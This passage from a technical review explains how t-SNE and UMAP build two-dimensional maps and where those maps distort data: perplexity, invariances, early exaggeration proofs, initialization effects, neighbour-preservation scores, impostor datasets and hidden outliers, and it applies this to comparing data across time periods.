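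The bandwidth σᵢ therefore decides how many neighbours count, and the user sets it indirectly through the perplexity:

Perp = 2ᴴ, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

If an item's probability is spread equally over k others, its perplexity is k, so perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. The narrow curve in the example has a perplexity of 2.04 and the wide one 2.87. The user chooses one perplexity for the whole dataset. For each item, the software tries a σᵢ, increases it if the resulting perplexity is too low, reduces it if the perplexity is too high, and repeats until the perplexity matches the chosen value. This search works because perplexity always rises with σᵢ.

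Items in dense regions get narrow curves and items in sparse regions get wide ones, so each has the same effective number of neighbours. A small group may have fewer items than that number. If ten new items appear in the later period and the perplexity is 30, each has only nine others in its group, so its curve must widen until some of the probability falls on unrelated items.

Van der Maaten and Hinton recommend perplexity values between 5 and 50 and say the results are fairly robust to the choice. *Preserving global structure*, a documentation page for the Python version openTSNE, describes a trade-off in which low perplexity favours local structure and high perplexity favours global structure. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, argue that a sensible perplexity is roughly the size of the clusters one expects to see.

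The probabilities so far are one-sided, since an outlier's nearest item may have many closer neighbours of its own. t-SNE averages the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of items. All the pᵢⱼ together sum to 1, so the average item has a total of 1/n. The probabilities p(j|i) for any one item sum to 1, so even the most isolated item has a total of at least 1/(2n), half the average. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula because a single Gaussian width for all pairs would give an outlier almost no weight, leaving its dot free to land anywhere. The side effect is that every item, however strange, has a substantial tie to something.

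### Changes that leave the probabilities the same

t-SNE keeps only the pᵢⱼ from the data, so a change to the data that doesn't alter them doesn't alter the set of possible maps. The pᵢⱼ depend only on the distances between points, which stay the same when the whole dataset is moved, rotated or reflected.

Rescaling has no effect either. If every distance grows by a factor c, the search finds a bandwidth of cσᵢ, and the factors of c² cancel inside each exponential. Two of the four simple changes, a uniform shift and a uniform spread, therefore don't show up when t-SNE maps the later period on its own. They can show up in a joint fit, because the later items move or spread relative to the earlier ones.

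A less obvious invariance concerns adding a constant C to all squared distances. Every exponential then gains the same factor:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²).

Adding the same constant to every squared distance from a point multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. For example, when 2σᵢ² = 1, squared distances of 101, 102 and 104 give the same probabilities as 1, 2 and 4, which are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The constant also leaves the perplexity at each bandwidth unchanged, so the search returns the same σᵢ.

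Real data can change in this way. If each item gets a new coordinate of its own, equal to √50 for that item and zero for all others, every squared distance rises by 100. In the example, the farthest neighbour was twice as far away as the nearest. After the change, the distances are 10.05, 10.10 and 10.20, so the farthest is only 1.5% farther away than the nearest, but t-SNE still draws the same map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property, which Lee and Verleysen had studied in 2011, to construct misleading maps.

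Measurement noise has roughly the same effect in high dimensions. Independent noise with standard deviation s in each of D coordinates adds about 2Ds² to every squared distance. For Gaussian noise and D = 768, this amount varies by only about 5% from pair to pair, so the map should change little until that variation is comparable to the real differences between distances. Bergam and colleagues mapped two Gaussian groups in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became nearly equal as the dimension rose, but the maps hardly changed. A noisier sensor in the later period could fold an Isomap map but might not visibly change a t-SNE map.

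This invariance can help if the noise is a nuisance, but it can mislead if the noise is the change of interest. It is no longer exact when the analyst first compresses the data with PCA, as van der Maaten and Hinton did when they reduced every dataset to 30 dimensions.

### Crowding and the heavy-tailed curve

SNE used a Gaussian on the map too, and its maps suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton called the crowding problem, which is that a plane has too little room for the neighbours that an item can have in many dimensions. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a plane. If items fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, 89% of them lie in the outermost fifth of its radius, compared with 36% for a disk. A map that gets the short distances right must therefore push moderately distant items much too far out. Each of those items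 then exerts a weak pull towards the centre, and thousands of these pulls together crush the map into a ball without gaps between groups.

t-SNE changes the curve that converts map distances into similarities. It uses a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹,

where yᵢ is the dot for item i and the sum covers all pairs of different dots. The table compares how far apart two dots must be for their similarity to fall to a given fraction of the similarity of two dots in the same place.

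| Similarity, relative to two dots in the same place | Map distance with SNE's Gaussian | Map distance with the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 1/100 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

Close pairs hardly move, but pairs of low similarity can sit several times farther apart without any penalty. This relieves crowding and lets gaps open between groups. The map therefore stretches the original distances, long ones far more than short ones.

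Cook and colleagues had tried a simpler remedy in 2007, adding a small uniform background to SNE's map similarities so that all distant dots repelled each other slightly. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that this usually worked better than SNE but was hard to optimise. If two halves of a cluster separated early, almost all of their similarity came from the background, and no force remained to reunite them. With the t-distribution, the pull between separated neighbours fades slowly with distance, so it can often bring them back together.

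### The cost and the forces

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of similarities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. It treats the two kinds of mistake very differently. Since the p's and the q's each sum to 1, adding qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ to every term leaves the total unchanged and makes each pair's share of the cost easy to read. Take two neighbours with pᵢⱼ = 0.01 whose dots are so far apart that qᵢⱼ = 0.0001. Their share is 0.036. Two strangers with the numbers reversed, pᵢⱼ = 0.0001 and qᵢⱼ = 0.01, cost 0.009, about a quarter as much. Moving the neighbours still farther apart raises their cost without limit, while the strangers' cost can never exceed qᵢⱼ.

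t-SNE therefore works hard to keep neighbours together and tolerates some strangers side by side. As on an LLE map, two overlapping groups may still be far apart in the original data.

To reduce C, the software repeatedly moves each dot a little in the direction that lowers the cost most. The calculation is short. Write wᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ and let Z be the sum of all the w's, so that qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/Z. Then

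C = constant − Σ pᵢⱼ ln wᵢⱼ + ln Z,

and differentiating with respect to one dot's position gives

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − 4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ).

The dots move against this gradient. The first sum pulls dot i towards the dots of its neighbours, and hardly towards any others, because pᵢⱼ is almost zero for those pairs. The second sum pushes every pair of dots apart, regardless of the data. Together, the sums act like springs that pull two dots together when pᵢⱼ exceeds qᵢⱼ and push them apart when pᵢⱼ is smaller.

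The repulsion between two dots weakens quickly with distance, and is about 250 times weaker at a distance of 10 than at 1. Two groups that share no neighbours and sit far apart therefore exert almost no force on each other, and C is nearly the same whether they are 20 or 40 units apart. The axes of a t-SNE map have no units, and they have no meaning because rotating or flipping the whole map does not change C.

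In 2008, van der Maaten and Hinton ran t-SNE for 1,000 steps at a perplexity of 40 and compared the results with Isomap and LLE at 12 neighbours. On 6,000 handwritten digits, t-SNE separated the ten classes almost perfectly, while the Isomap and LLE maps had large overlaps. On 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles, t-SNE drew many of the objects as closed loops. The Isomap and LLE maps showed only a few objects, because the neighbour graph split into disconnected pieces and the researchers plotted only the largest. The comparison does not establish that t-SNE is better for smooth, continuous data, because data made of distinct groups suit t-SNE and each method ran at a single setting. De Bodt and colleagues list t-SNE as a method for showing clusters, and Isomap and LLE for showing continuous structure.

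The basic method compares every pair of items, which becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 items. Van der Maaten and Hinton handled the full set of 60,000 digits by displaying 6,000 and computing pᵢⱼ from random walks through a neighbour graph of the whole set. Each walk starts at a displayed item and stops when it reaches another. Because the result averages over all paths, one false link affects it much less than in Isomap. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest dot on this map had an error rate of 5.13%, compared with 5.75% for one that used the original 784 pixels.

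### Early exaggeration, and what it guarantees

The function t-SNE minimizes has many local minima, so where the dots end up depends on the path they take. To help them reach a good arrangement, t-SNE multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a factor α during the first steps. Van der Maaten and Hinton used α = 4 for 50 steps, and van der Maaten's faster 2014 version uses α = 12 for 250 steps. This strengthens attraction relative to repulsion, so each group contracts into a tight clump, leaving empty space for the clumps to move past one another. The software then restores the original pᵢⱼ values, and the clumps expand.

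This trick turned out to be the part that mathematicians could analyse. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that a cluster shrinks exponentially fast during early exaggeration if

1/100 ≤ αh Σ pᵢⱼ ≤ 9/10,

where h is the step size and the sum covers the other members of item i's cluster. The shrinking continues until the cluster's diameter is at most

c · h · (α Σ′ pᵢⱼ + 1/n),

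where Σ′ covers the items in all other clusters and c is a constant, which appears to be about 10 for well-clustered data. If almost no probability leaks between clusters, h = 1 and n = 10,000, the diameter falls to about 0.001, starting from dots scattered over a square 0.02 wide. The usual settings, α = 12 and h = 200, satisfy the condition up to roughly 20,000 items. Beyond that, shrinking slows, and the researchers recommend raising αh to about n/10.

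The theorem does not rule out two clusters shrinking to the same spot, although Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely with a random start. Arora and colleagues ruled it out for data that meet two conditions. Within each cluster, squared distances must concentrate around a value b, with none below b/(1 + γ) and with at least 51% of the cluster within squared distance b of each item. Between clusters, every squared distance must be at least (1 + γ ln n) times the larger of the two clusters' b values. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, items in different clusters must be about 1.4 times as far apart as a typical pair within one cluster.

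If there are also few clusters compared with n and none is too small, then every cluster becomes visible with probability at least 0.99 over the random start. The researchers call a cluster visible if each of its dots is at least twice as far from any dot outside the cluster as from any dot inside it.

The conditions can hold even when the centres of clusters are much closer together than the clusters' radius. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, it is enough for the centres to be about d^¼ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cluster has a radius of about √d. In 768 dimensions, the distance is about 5 and the radius about 28. Arora and colleagues also sampled points from ten Gaussian clusters with centres half a radius apart. t-SNE separated the clusters, while PCA and a random projection merged them.

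A partial result covers two groups of equal size with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. In this case, t-SNE provably shows the tighter group as a visible cluster, up to a small share of errors. This resembles pooling data from an earlier period with later data that have spread out around the same mean.

These proofs apply to the early exaggeration phase, with settings that differ from the usual ones. They show only that clusters in the data produce clusters on the map. Bergam and colleagues proved that clusters on the map do not imply clusters in the data, since data with almost no separation can produce the same map as well-separated data. They also cite Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that do not meet Arora's conditions and that t-SNE maps poorly.

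The argument for why clusters stay apart also explains a weakness of t-SNE, which is that the clusters' positions relative to each other are a matter of chance. The forces among a cluster's own dots are equal and opposite, so they cannot move its centre, and the forces from other clusters are tiny. In Arora's proof, each centre therefore ends up close to where it began, and the clusters are separate because the random start put their centres in slightly different places.

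### Starting positions and random seeds

Van der Maaten and Hinton started with the dots placed at random very close to the origin. They acknowledged that each run may give a different map, but found that the quality varied little between runs. This is possible because the cost function has nearly the same value for very different arrangements of distant groups.

Linderman and Steinerberger showed that a random start causes t-SNE with default settings to tangle even a straight line of points. On the Swiss roll, t-SNE produced knots that the later steps could not undo. In both cases, stronger early exaggeration, with αh near n/10, put the points in the right order.

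Kobak and Linderman tested the effect of starting positions in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021). They were responding to Becht and colleagues, who had argued that UMAP, a newer method that also balances attraction and repulsion, keeps global structure better than t-SNE, but had started t-SNE at random and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps. Kobak and Linderman ran each method from both random and informed starts, using PCA coordinates as the informed start for t-SNE, on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells.

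They correlated distances between cells in the original data with distances on the map. They also correlated the coordinates of 200,000 randomly chosen cells on a map of only those cells with the same cells' coordinates on the map of the full set.

| Method and start | Distances kept, three datasets | Layout repeated from a subsample, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
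| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

The initial positions of the points accounted for most of the difference between t-SNE and UMAP that Becht's team had credited to the algorithm. Kobak and Linderman recommend using informative initial positions by default for both methods.

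The last column matters most for comparing periods. With random starts, the t-SNE layouts of the full set and a random subsample barely correlated, even though both come from the same distribution. An analyst who mapped two periods this way could see groups in new places when the data were stable. A PCA start largely removes this false change, but long distances on the map remain unreliable, since their correlation with the original distances was still only 0.28 to 0.66.

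Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, makes a map reproducible but no more accurate. Varying the seed is more informative. *The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) suggests that structure that persists across several random starts is probably trustworthy. Repeating a run from the same PCA start is a weaker check, because the runs share any errors in that start. Agreement with spectral clustering, which groups items using the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that early exaggeration, with their settings, is approximately a form of spectral clustering, and they warn against using the two methods to verify each other.

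### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), is the most common alternative to t-SNE. It links each item to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link the weight exp(−max(0, d − ρᵢ)/σᵢ), where d is the distance, ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σᵢ is set so that the item's weights sum to log₂ k. It combines the weights a and b of the two directions into a + b − ab, starts from a spectral layout, and then pulls linked dots together and pushes randomly sampled pairs apart. UMAP maps usually have tighter clusters with more white space between them. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) traced this to the sampling, which implicitly fixes the normalising sum Z at a far larger value than t-SNE reaches, so linked dots must move much closer together to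 match it. Varying that value produced a continuous range of maps that includes close matches to both methods, so the width of the gaps depends partly on the choice of algorithm. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) also reproduced UMAP's maps with a version of LLE that uses nonlinear similarities. Like t-SNE, UMAP gives the same weights when the data are shifted or uniformly rescaled. Its weights also stay the same when a constant is added to every distance, because d and ρᵢ rise equally, whereas t-SNE's stay the same when a constant is added to every squared distance.

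## What t-SNE maps distort, and how distortion is measured

t-SNE's heavy-tailed curve reduces crowding on the map, but a plane still has too little room to keep every item's neighbours together, so any flat map will contain some errors. Other errors come from t-SNE's own formulas, which can make weak clusters look strong, hide real clusters or place an outlier too close to the other items.

### Why every flat map misplaces items

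Suppose an item has six neighbours, none of which is a neighbour of another. A faithful map would put all six dots within some distance r of the item's dot and more than r from one another. Only five dots fit this way on a plane, because with six, at least two would lie in directions from the item that differ by 60 degrees or less, and those two would be at most r apart. With 768 axes, at least 1,536 points fit, since moving one step forwards and one step backwards from the item along each axis gives points that are all at least 1.41 steps apart.

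Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions a map needs to keep all neighbours closer than r and all non-neighbours at least αr apart, where an α below 1 tolerates some overlap. For any α between 0 and 2, they proved that the number must grow at least in proportion to log n for almost every neighbour graph on n items. If the map uses straight-line distances and α is 1, so that a reader could recover the whole graph from the dots, the number must grow in proportion to n. When α is above 1, the log n requirement holds even for data with clear clusters in which all the items within each cluster are neighbours. This is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE separates well-defined clusters, because a map can put every item in the right cluster and still show the wrong neighbours inside it.

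"Almost every graph" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a graph drawn at random from all possible graphs links about half of all pairs, unlike a graph of ten nearest neighbours. If every item has the same small number of links, the bound is a little lower, about log n divided by log log n. The theorem also counts a map as a failure if it gets a single pair wrong, so it proves that errors exist but not how many.

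*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) states a similar result for dots that are wrongly close. If n dots fit inside a circle of radius B, the typical spacing between them is about B/√n, however far apart the items were. So for random high-dimensional data and any such map, nearly every item has another item that is at least 0.2 away in the original space but whose dot is within 3Bg/√n of its own, where g grows slowly with n. With a million items, a radius of 1 and g = 10, that distance is 0.03.

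Preserving distances takes even more dimensions. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, calculated that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20% would require at least 1,842. Their figure matches the standard formula 8 ln n / ε², which gives a number of dimensions that is always enough, so a particular dataset may need far fewer.

### False neighbours and missed neighbours

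*Information Retrieval Perspective to Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Venna, Peltonen and colleagues, 2010) uses points on a sphere to show the two ways a map can get neighbours wrong. One map cuts the sphere open and unfolds it, so neighbours on either side of the cut end up far apart and are missed. The other squashes the sphere flat, which keeps neighbours together but puts points from opposite sides on top of each other, making them false neighbours. The paper also shows that SNE's cost function counts only missed neighbours.

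Trustworthiness measures false neighbours. For each item i, it looks at the k nearest dots on the map and picks out those that are not among the k nearest items in the original space. If r(i, j) is the rank of item j by original distance from i, with 1 for the nearest, then

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k),

where the inner sum covers only the false neighbours of i. A false neighbour that was really the 11th nearest costs little, and one from the far side of the data costs a lot. Continuity is the mirror image and measures missed neighbours. Its inner sum covers the items that are among i's k nearest in the original space but not on the map, and it uses their ranks on the map. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) credits both measures to Kaski and colleagues. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) advises paying most attention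 to trustworthiness at small k.

Both scores can overstate how well a map preserves neighbours. With 1,000 items and k = 10, a map with its dots placed at random has a trustworthiness of about 0.5, not 0. If every item has one false neighbour on the map that is its 500th nearest in the original data, trustworthiness is 0.95. If the map replaces every item's ten nearest neighbours with its 11th to 20th nearest, trustworthiness is 0.994, although the map keeps none of the original ten. A simpler measure, the share of the k nearest neighbours that stay the same on the map, would be 0 in that case.

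None of these measures captures the layout of the islands. If every island has more than k items, moving the islands without letting them touch leaves trustworthiness unchanged. The usual measure of the overall layout is the correlation between original distances and map distances over all pairs. Most pairs are far apart, so this correlation barely reflects whether the map preserves neighbours. It also stays the same when every original distance grows by the same amount, so it does not detect a map that exaggerates gaps.

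### How the methods score

De Bodt and colleagues used measures of this kind to score PCA, MDS, Laplacian eigenmaps, PHATE, t-SNE and UMAP. PHATE, like Isomap, applies MDS to distances computed from a neighbour graph, but false links affect it less. The table gives the share of the ten nearest neighbours that each map kept, then the correlation of distances.

| Data | PCA | Laplacian eigenmaps | PHATE | t-SNE | UMAP |
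|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,800 mouse brain cells | 0.02; 0.92 | 0.11; 0.25 | 0.19; 0.34 | 0.46; 0.45 | 0.25; 0.53 |
| 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 0.02; 0.88 | 0.07; 0.73 | 0.14; 0.72 | 0.38; 0.67 | 0.21; 0.64 |
| 3,450 human genomes | 0.04; 0.83 | 0.04; 0.30 | 0.12; 0.65 | 0.20; 0.68 | 0.14; 0.46 |
| 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs | 0.00; 0.32 | 0.01; 0.18 | 0.02; 0.14 | 0.26; 0.27 | 0.08; 0.23 |

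t-SNE kept the most neighbours, but it still lost more than half of them on every dataset. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, which most resemble the document collections that people compare over time, it kept about a quarter. That is far better than chance, since ten dots picked at random from 485,900 would almost never include a true neighbour. MDS had the highest correlation of distances for the paragraphs, 0.63, although its map was blurred.

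De Bodt and colleagues did not include Isomap or LLE in their comparison. Venna and colleagues report that several methods designed to find manifolds had severe difficulties when limited to two-dimensional output. De Bodt and colleagues also ran the methods largely at their default settings, and other settings could change the scores. Espadoto, Martins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Quantitative Survey of Dimension Reduction Techniques*, designed a benchmark of 44 methods and 18 datasets that searches for the best settings for each method before comparing them.

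Such measurements were once uncommon. Venna and colleagues cite a survey of 69 papers on dimensionality reduction from 2000 to 2006, 28 of which offered only pictures as evidence of quality. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the scores are still better for comparing methods than for deciding whether one map is good enough, because nobody knows the best score a given dataset allows.

### Strong and weak clusters can give the same map

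Bergam and colleagues asked how much a t-SNE map shows about the strength of the clusters in the data, which they measured with the silhouette score. If a is an item's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the item's score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The dataset's score is the average over all items. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means none.

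For any dataset and any ε between 0 and 1, there is provably another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times as large and for which t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible final maps, at every perplexity. This is because t-SNE's probabilities don't change when all squared distances are multiplied by the same positive constant or increased by the same amount. Suppose items are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 3 apart between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Multiplying them by 0.02/9 and adding 1 gives 1.002 and 1.02, so the new distances are 1.001 and 1.010. The silhouette score falls to 0.009, but the possible t-SNE maps stay the same.

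They also found a map of two equal-sized clusters with a perfect silhouette score of 1. This same map is the best possible one for a series of datasets whose own scores cover every level between 0 and 1.

To show that this can happen with real measurements, they took a standard set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and built an "impostor" dataset with the recipe above. The two t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were much less separated in the data itself. UMAP also produced similar clusters for both datasets, but in different places.

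A map gets the same trustworthiness and continuity scores for the impostor as for the original data, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order of the distances unchanged. In the two-cluster example, the correlation of distances is also the same for both datasets. De Bodt and colleagues include a measure that differs between them, the σ-distortion. It divides each map distance by the corresponding distance in the data, divides these ratios by their mean and takes the variance. If a map drew the two clusters with distances of 1 and 3, its σ-distortion would be 0 for the original data and about 0.25 for the impostor.

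The impostor data have the same nearest neighbours as the real cells, so their map correctly shows which cells are most alike. It doesn't show whether the difference between two clusters is large or tiny, so a gap on the map is not enough to conclude that two groups are very different.

### When all items are almost equally far apart

The same property makes t-SNE unstable on data in which every pair of items is nearly the same distance apart. Bergam and colleagues proved that, however small ε is, every final map t-SNE can produce is also a map of some dataset whose squared distances all lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. So two datasets whose distances differ by a fraction of a percent can have completely different maps. Starting from 200 points all exactly one unit apart, the researchers got strikingly different t-SNE maps by changing the distances by 1% or less. UMAP was also extremely unstable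 on these datasets.

The researchers chose the changes to produce those pictures, so the experiment does not show that ordinary noise would produce them. But distances between high-dimensional items tend to become similar, and a map does not show this. An analyst can check for it by plotting the original distances before trusting a cluster.

### One added point can hide two clusters

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two groups. They then added a single point at the mean of the data, and the two groups disappeared from the map. PCA's map hardly changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

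One point can do this because, in high dimensions, two random points from the same cluster differ in every coordinate and so are about √2 times as far apart as either is from the cluster's centre. If the clusters are not too far apart, the point at the overall mean is therefore closer to almost every item than any other item is. It takes up much of each item's probability, especially at lower perplexities, leaving less for the item's own cluster.

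At a perplexity of 1, all the probability goes to the nearest neighbour, so Bergam and colleagues could prove the result exactly. One dataset has all points one unit apart and no clusters. The other has two clusters, with squared distances of 1 inside them and 3 between them, and a silhouette score of 0.42. In both, the squared distance from any point to the mean is below 1, so a point added at the mean is every other point's nearest neighbour. With that point added, the two datasets have identical probabilities and the same set of possible maps.

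They also ran a test on 2,225 BBC news articles from five sections, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They added 220 central points, each made by averaging the centre of a large group of articles with ten random articles. This could halve the silhouette score of the five sections on the map. Adding five times as many points (1,100) far from all the articles did not blur the sections.

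A single central point affected UMAP less, although several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably. Bergam and colleagues placed these artificial points deliberately to distort the maps. It is unclear how often real collections contain such points, but an analyst can look for them by counting how many items have the same nearest neighbour.

### How t-SNE hides outliers

The far points did little harm because t-SNE limits how far outliers can be from the other points on the map. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty strip that separates it from all the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They proved that this number is at most about 3.27 on any finished t-SNE map when the number of points is large, even if the outlier was a million diameters away in the original data.

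The reason is an imbalance between the two sets of similarities. As an earlier section explained, every item's probabilities in the original data sum to at least 1/(2n), so some attraction always acts on it. On the map, the outlier's similarities sum to at most

1 / (2 + (n − 2)(1 + γ²)/(1 + β²)),

where γ is the distance from the outlier's dot to the nearest other dot and β is the diameter of the rest. With 1,000 items, a diameter of 10 and an outlier 30 away, the limit is 0.00011, while the original probabilities sum to at least 0.0005. Attraction is then much stronger than repulsion, and t-SNE pulls the dot back towards the others.

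A dot three diameters away from everything else would still be easy to spot, so the theorem alone is not a serious concern. The experiments showed a bigger problem. Outliers seldom scored above 0.2 in the t-SNE maps, and t-SNE sometimes drew them in the middle of the other dots. PCA roughly preserved their original scores.

The clearest example uses financial records, of which 0.172% are fraudulent. Bergam and colleagues mapped a sample of 5,050 records, 50 of them fraudulent, with 30 measurements each. All 50 were outliers in the original data. PCA kept most of them apart from the legitimate records, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP has the same weakness and tends to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE puts them at the edge.

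PCA has its own problem with outliers, because enough of them can dominate the map. When Bergam and colleagues added up to 100 outliers to two Gaussian clusters, the outliers came to dominate the PCA map, while t-SNE still showed the two clusters. An analyst looking for a few unusual new items should therefore start with PCA or the original distances, and should not take a t-SNE map with no visible outliers as evidence that there are none.

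### Reading islands, gaps and empty areas

The size of an island depends little on how varied its items are. Because the bandwidths adapt to local spacing, two distant groups with the same shape and number of items become islands of about the same size, even if one group is ten times as spread out. The number of items matters more, because all dots repel one another and a larger group takes up more room. Crowded and sparse areas of a map are therefore a poor guide to density in the original data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, which introduces software for locating distorted parts of a map, lists the failure to show differences in density among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP, along with exaggerated clusters and false trajectories.

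The width of a gap is no more reliable, since it depends mostly on the groups' starting positions. An empty area between two groups also doesn't rule out items intermediate between them. De Bodt and colleagues note that on the maps of human genomes, someone whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. PCA placed Central and South American people, who often have mixed ancestry, between the groups from which they descend.

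Perplexity affects all these features. At a low setting, only a few neighbours attract each dot, so a continuous group can break into several clumps, while at a high setting a small group can merge with another. *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, a tutorial for biologists, warns that the number of clusters on a t-SNE map may vary strongly with perplexity.

Chari and Pachter saw such changes in cells from mouse embryos, some grown in the womb and some in culture. They drew t-SNE maps at perplexities of 5 and 50, and UMAP maps with 5 and 50 neighbours. One population seemed to exist in only one kind of embryo at one setting but merged into a larger group at the other. Relative densities also changed. They also found that UMAP could break the Swiss roll into separate islands. An island that appears at only one setting is therefore weak evidence of a real group. One that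 persists across settings is better evidence, but it can still mislead, because the impostor datasets give the same maps as the originals at every perplexity.

### Are the maps worth using?

Chari and Pachter concluded that two-dimensional maps of single-cell data are "counter-productive" for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which means that maps typically kept fewer than about 14 of a cell's 30 neighbours. Rankings of cell types by similarity on the maps correlated with the original rankings at 0.4 or less. Maps could also make two well-mixed sets of cells look separate, or separate sets look mixed.

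Some of this distortion comes from an earlier step. Biologists usually reduce the data to about 50 dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE or UMAP, and Chari and Pachter found that many neighbours had already changed at that stage.

Their best-known argument uses a map shaped like an elephant. They trained a neural network, called Picasso, to arrange cells in any outline the user chooses while preserving distances as well as it can. They checked how well different maps preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant-shaped map did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and better on spread. They argued that if an elephant-shaped map is as faithful as a t-SNE map, the shapes on a t-SNE map are arbitrary.

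Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but disputed what they mean. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. Lause and colleagues added measures of neighbours and clusters. They could predict a cell's type from its nearest dots more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of the ten nearest neighbours, compared with less than 5% for the other two. The cell types came from clustering, which might favour maps that show clusters, so the researchers repeated the comparison on simulated data with known types and reached the same conclusion.

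This is a convincing answer to the elephant argument. No method kept as many as 40% of the exact neighbours, but the replacements usually came from nearby and were of the same type, so a map can lose most exact neighbours and still be informative. However, Lause and colleagues deliberately answered only the elephant argument. They did not address Chari and Pachter's finding that apparent differences in density between two conditions depend on the settings, which is the more serious objection for anyone comparing two sets of data. A high score for predicting cell types does not answer this objection, because a map can separate the types perfectly and still misrepresent how crowded each one is.

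De Bodt and colleagues side with the defenders. They compare the maps to microscopes and point out that clustering algorithms, which attract less criticism, also depend on subjective choices and arguably distort the data more. Their review is not independent, since its authors include Kobak and McInnes, who helped to create UMAP. But they concede much of the critics' case in their rules for researchers. They tell them not to run calculations on two-dimensional coordinates, to remove the axis marks from t-SNE plots because they suggest measurable distances, to try several methods and settings, and to publish a quality score when an argument relies heavily on a map. Lause and colleagues likewise advise against using the maps for quantitative analysis, and say that researchers should check any insight in the original data.

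The remaining disagreement is about how researchers use these maps. Defenders assume that a map only suggests ideas, which researchers then test. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which examined practice in biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers frequently use such pictures to confirm ideas as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. PCA was much more common than t-SNE or UMAP in these fields, so the habit is not limited to the newer methods. De Bodt and colleagues cite user studies in which people treated the methods as black boxes and preferred eye-catching maps, which tend to have well-separated groups.

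Chari and Pachter point out that common software for single-cell data passes the same neighbour graph to both the clustering algorithm and the mapping algorithm. The clusters and the islands on the map will therefore agree even if the graph is wrong, so their agreement does not confirm that either is right.

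## Fitting a separate map to each period

The simplest way to compare two periods is to run the same method on each and put the two maps side by side. This can mislead, because some real changes in the data leave the map exactly as it was, and maps of unchanged data can look very different from each other.

### Real changes that leave no trace

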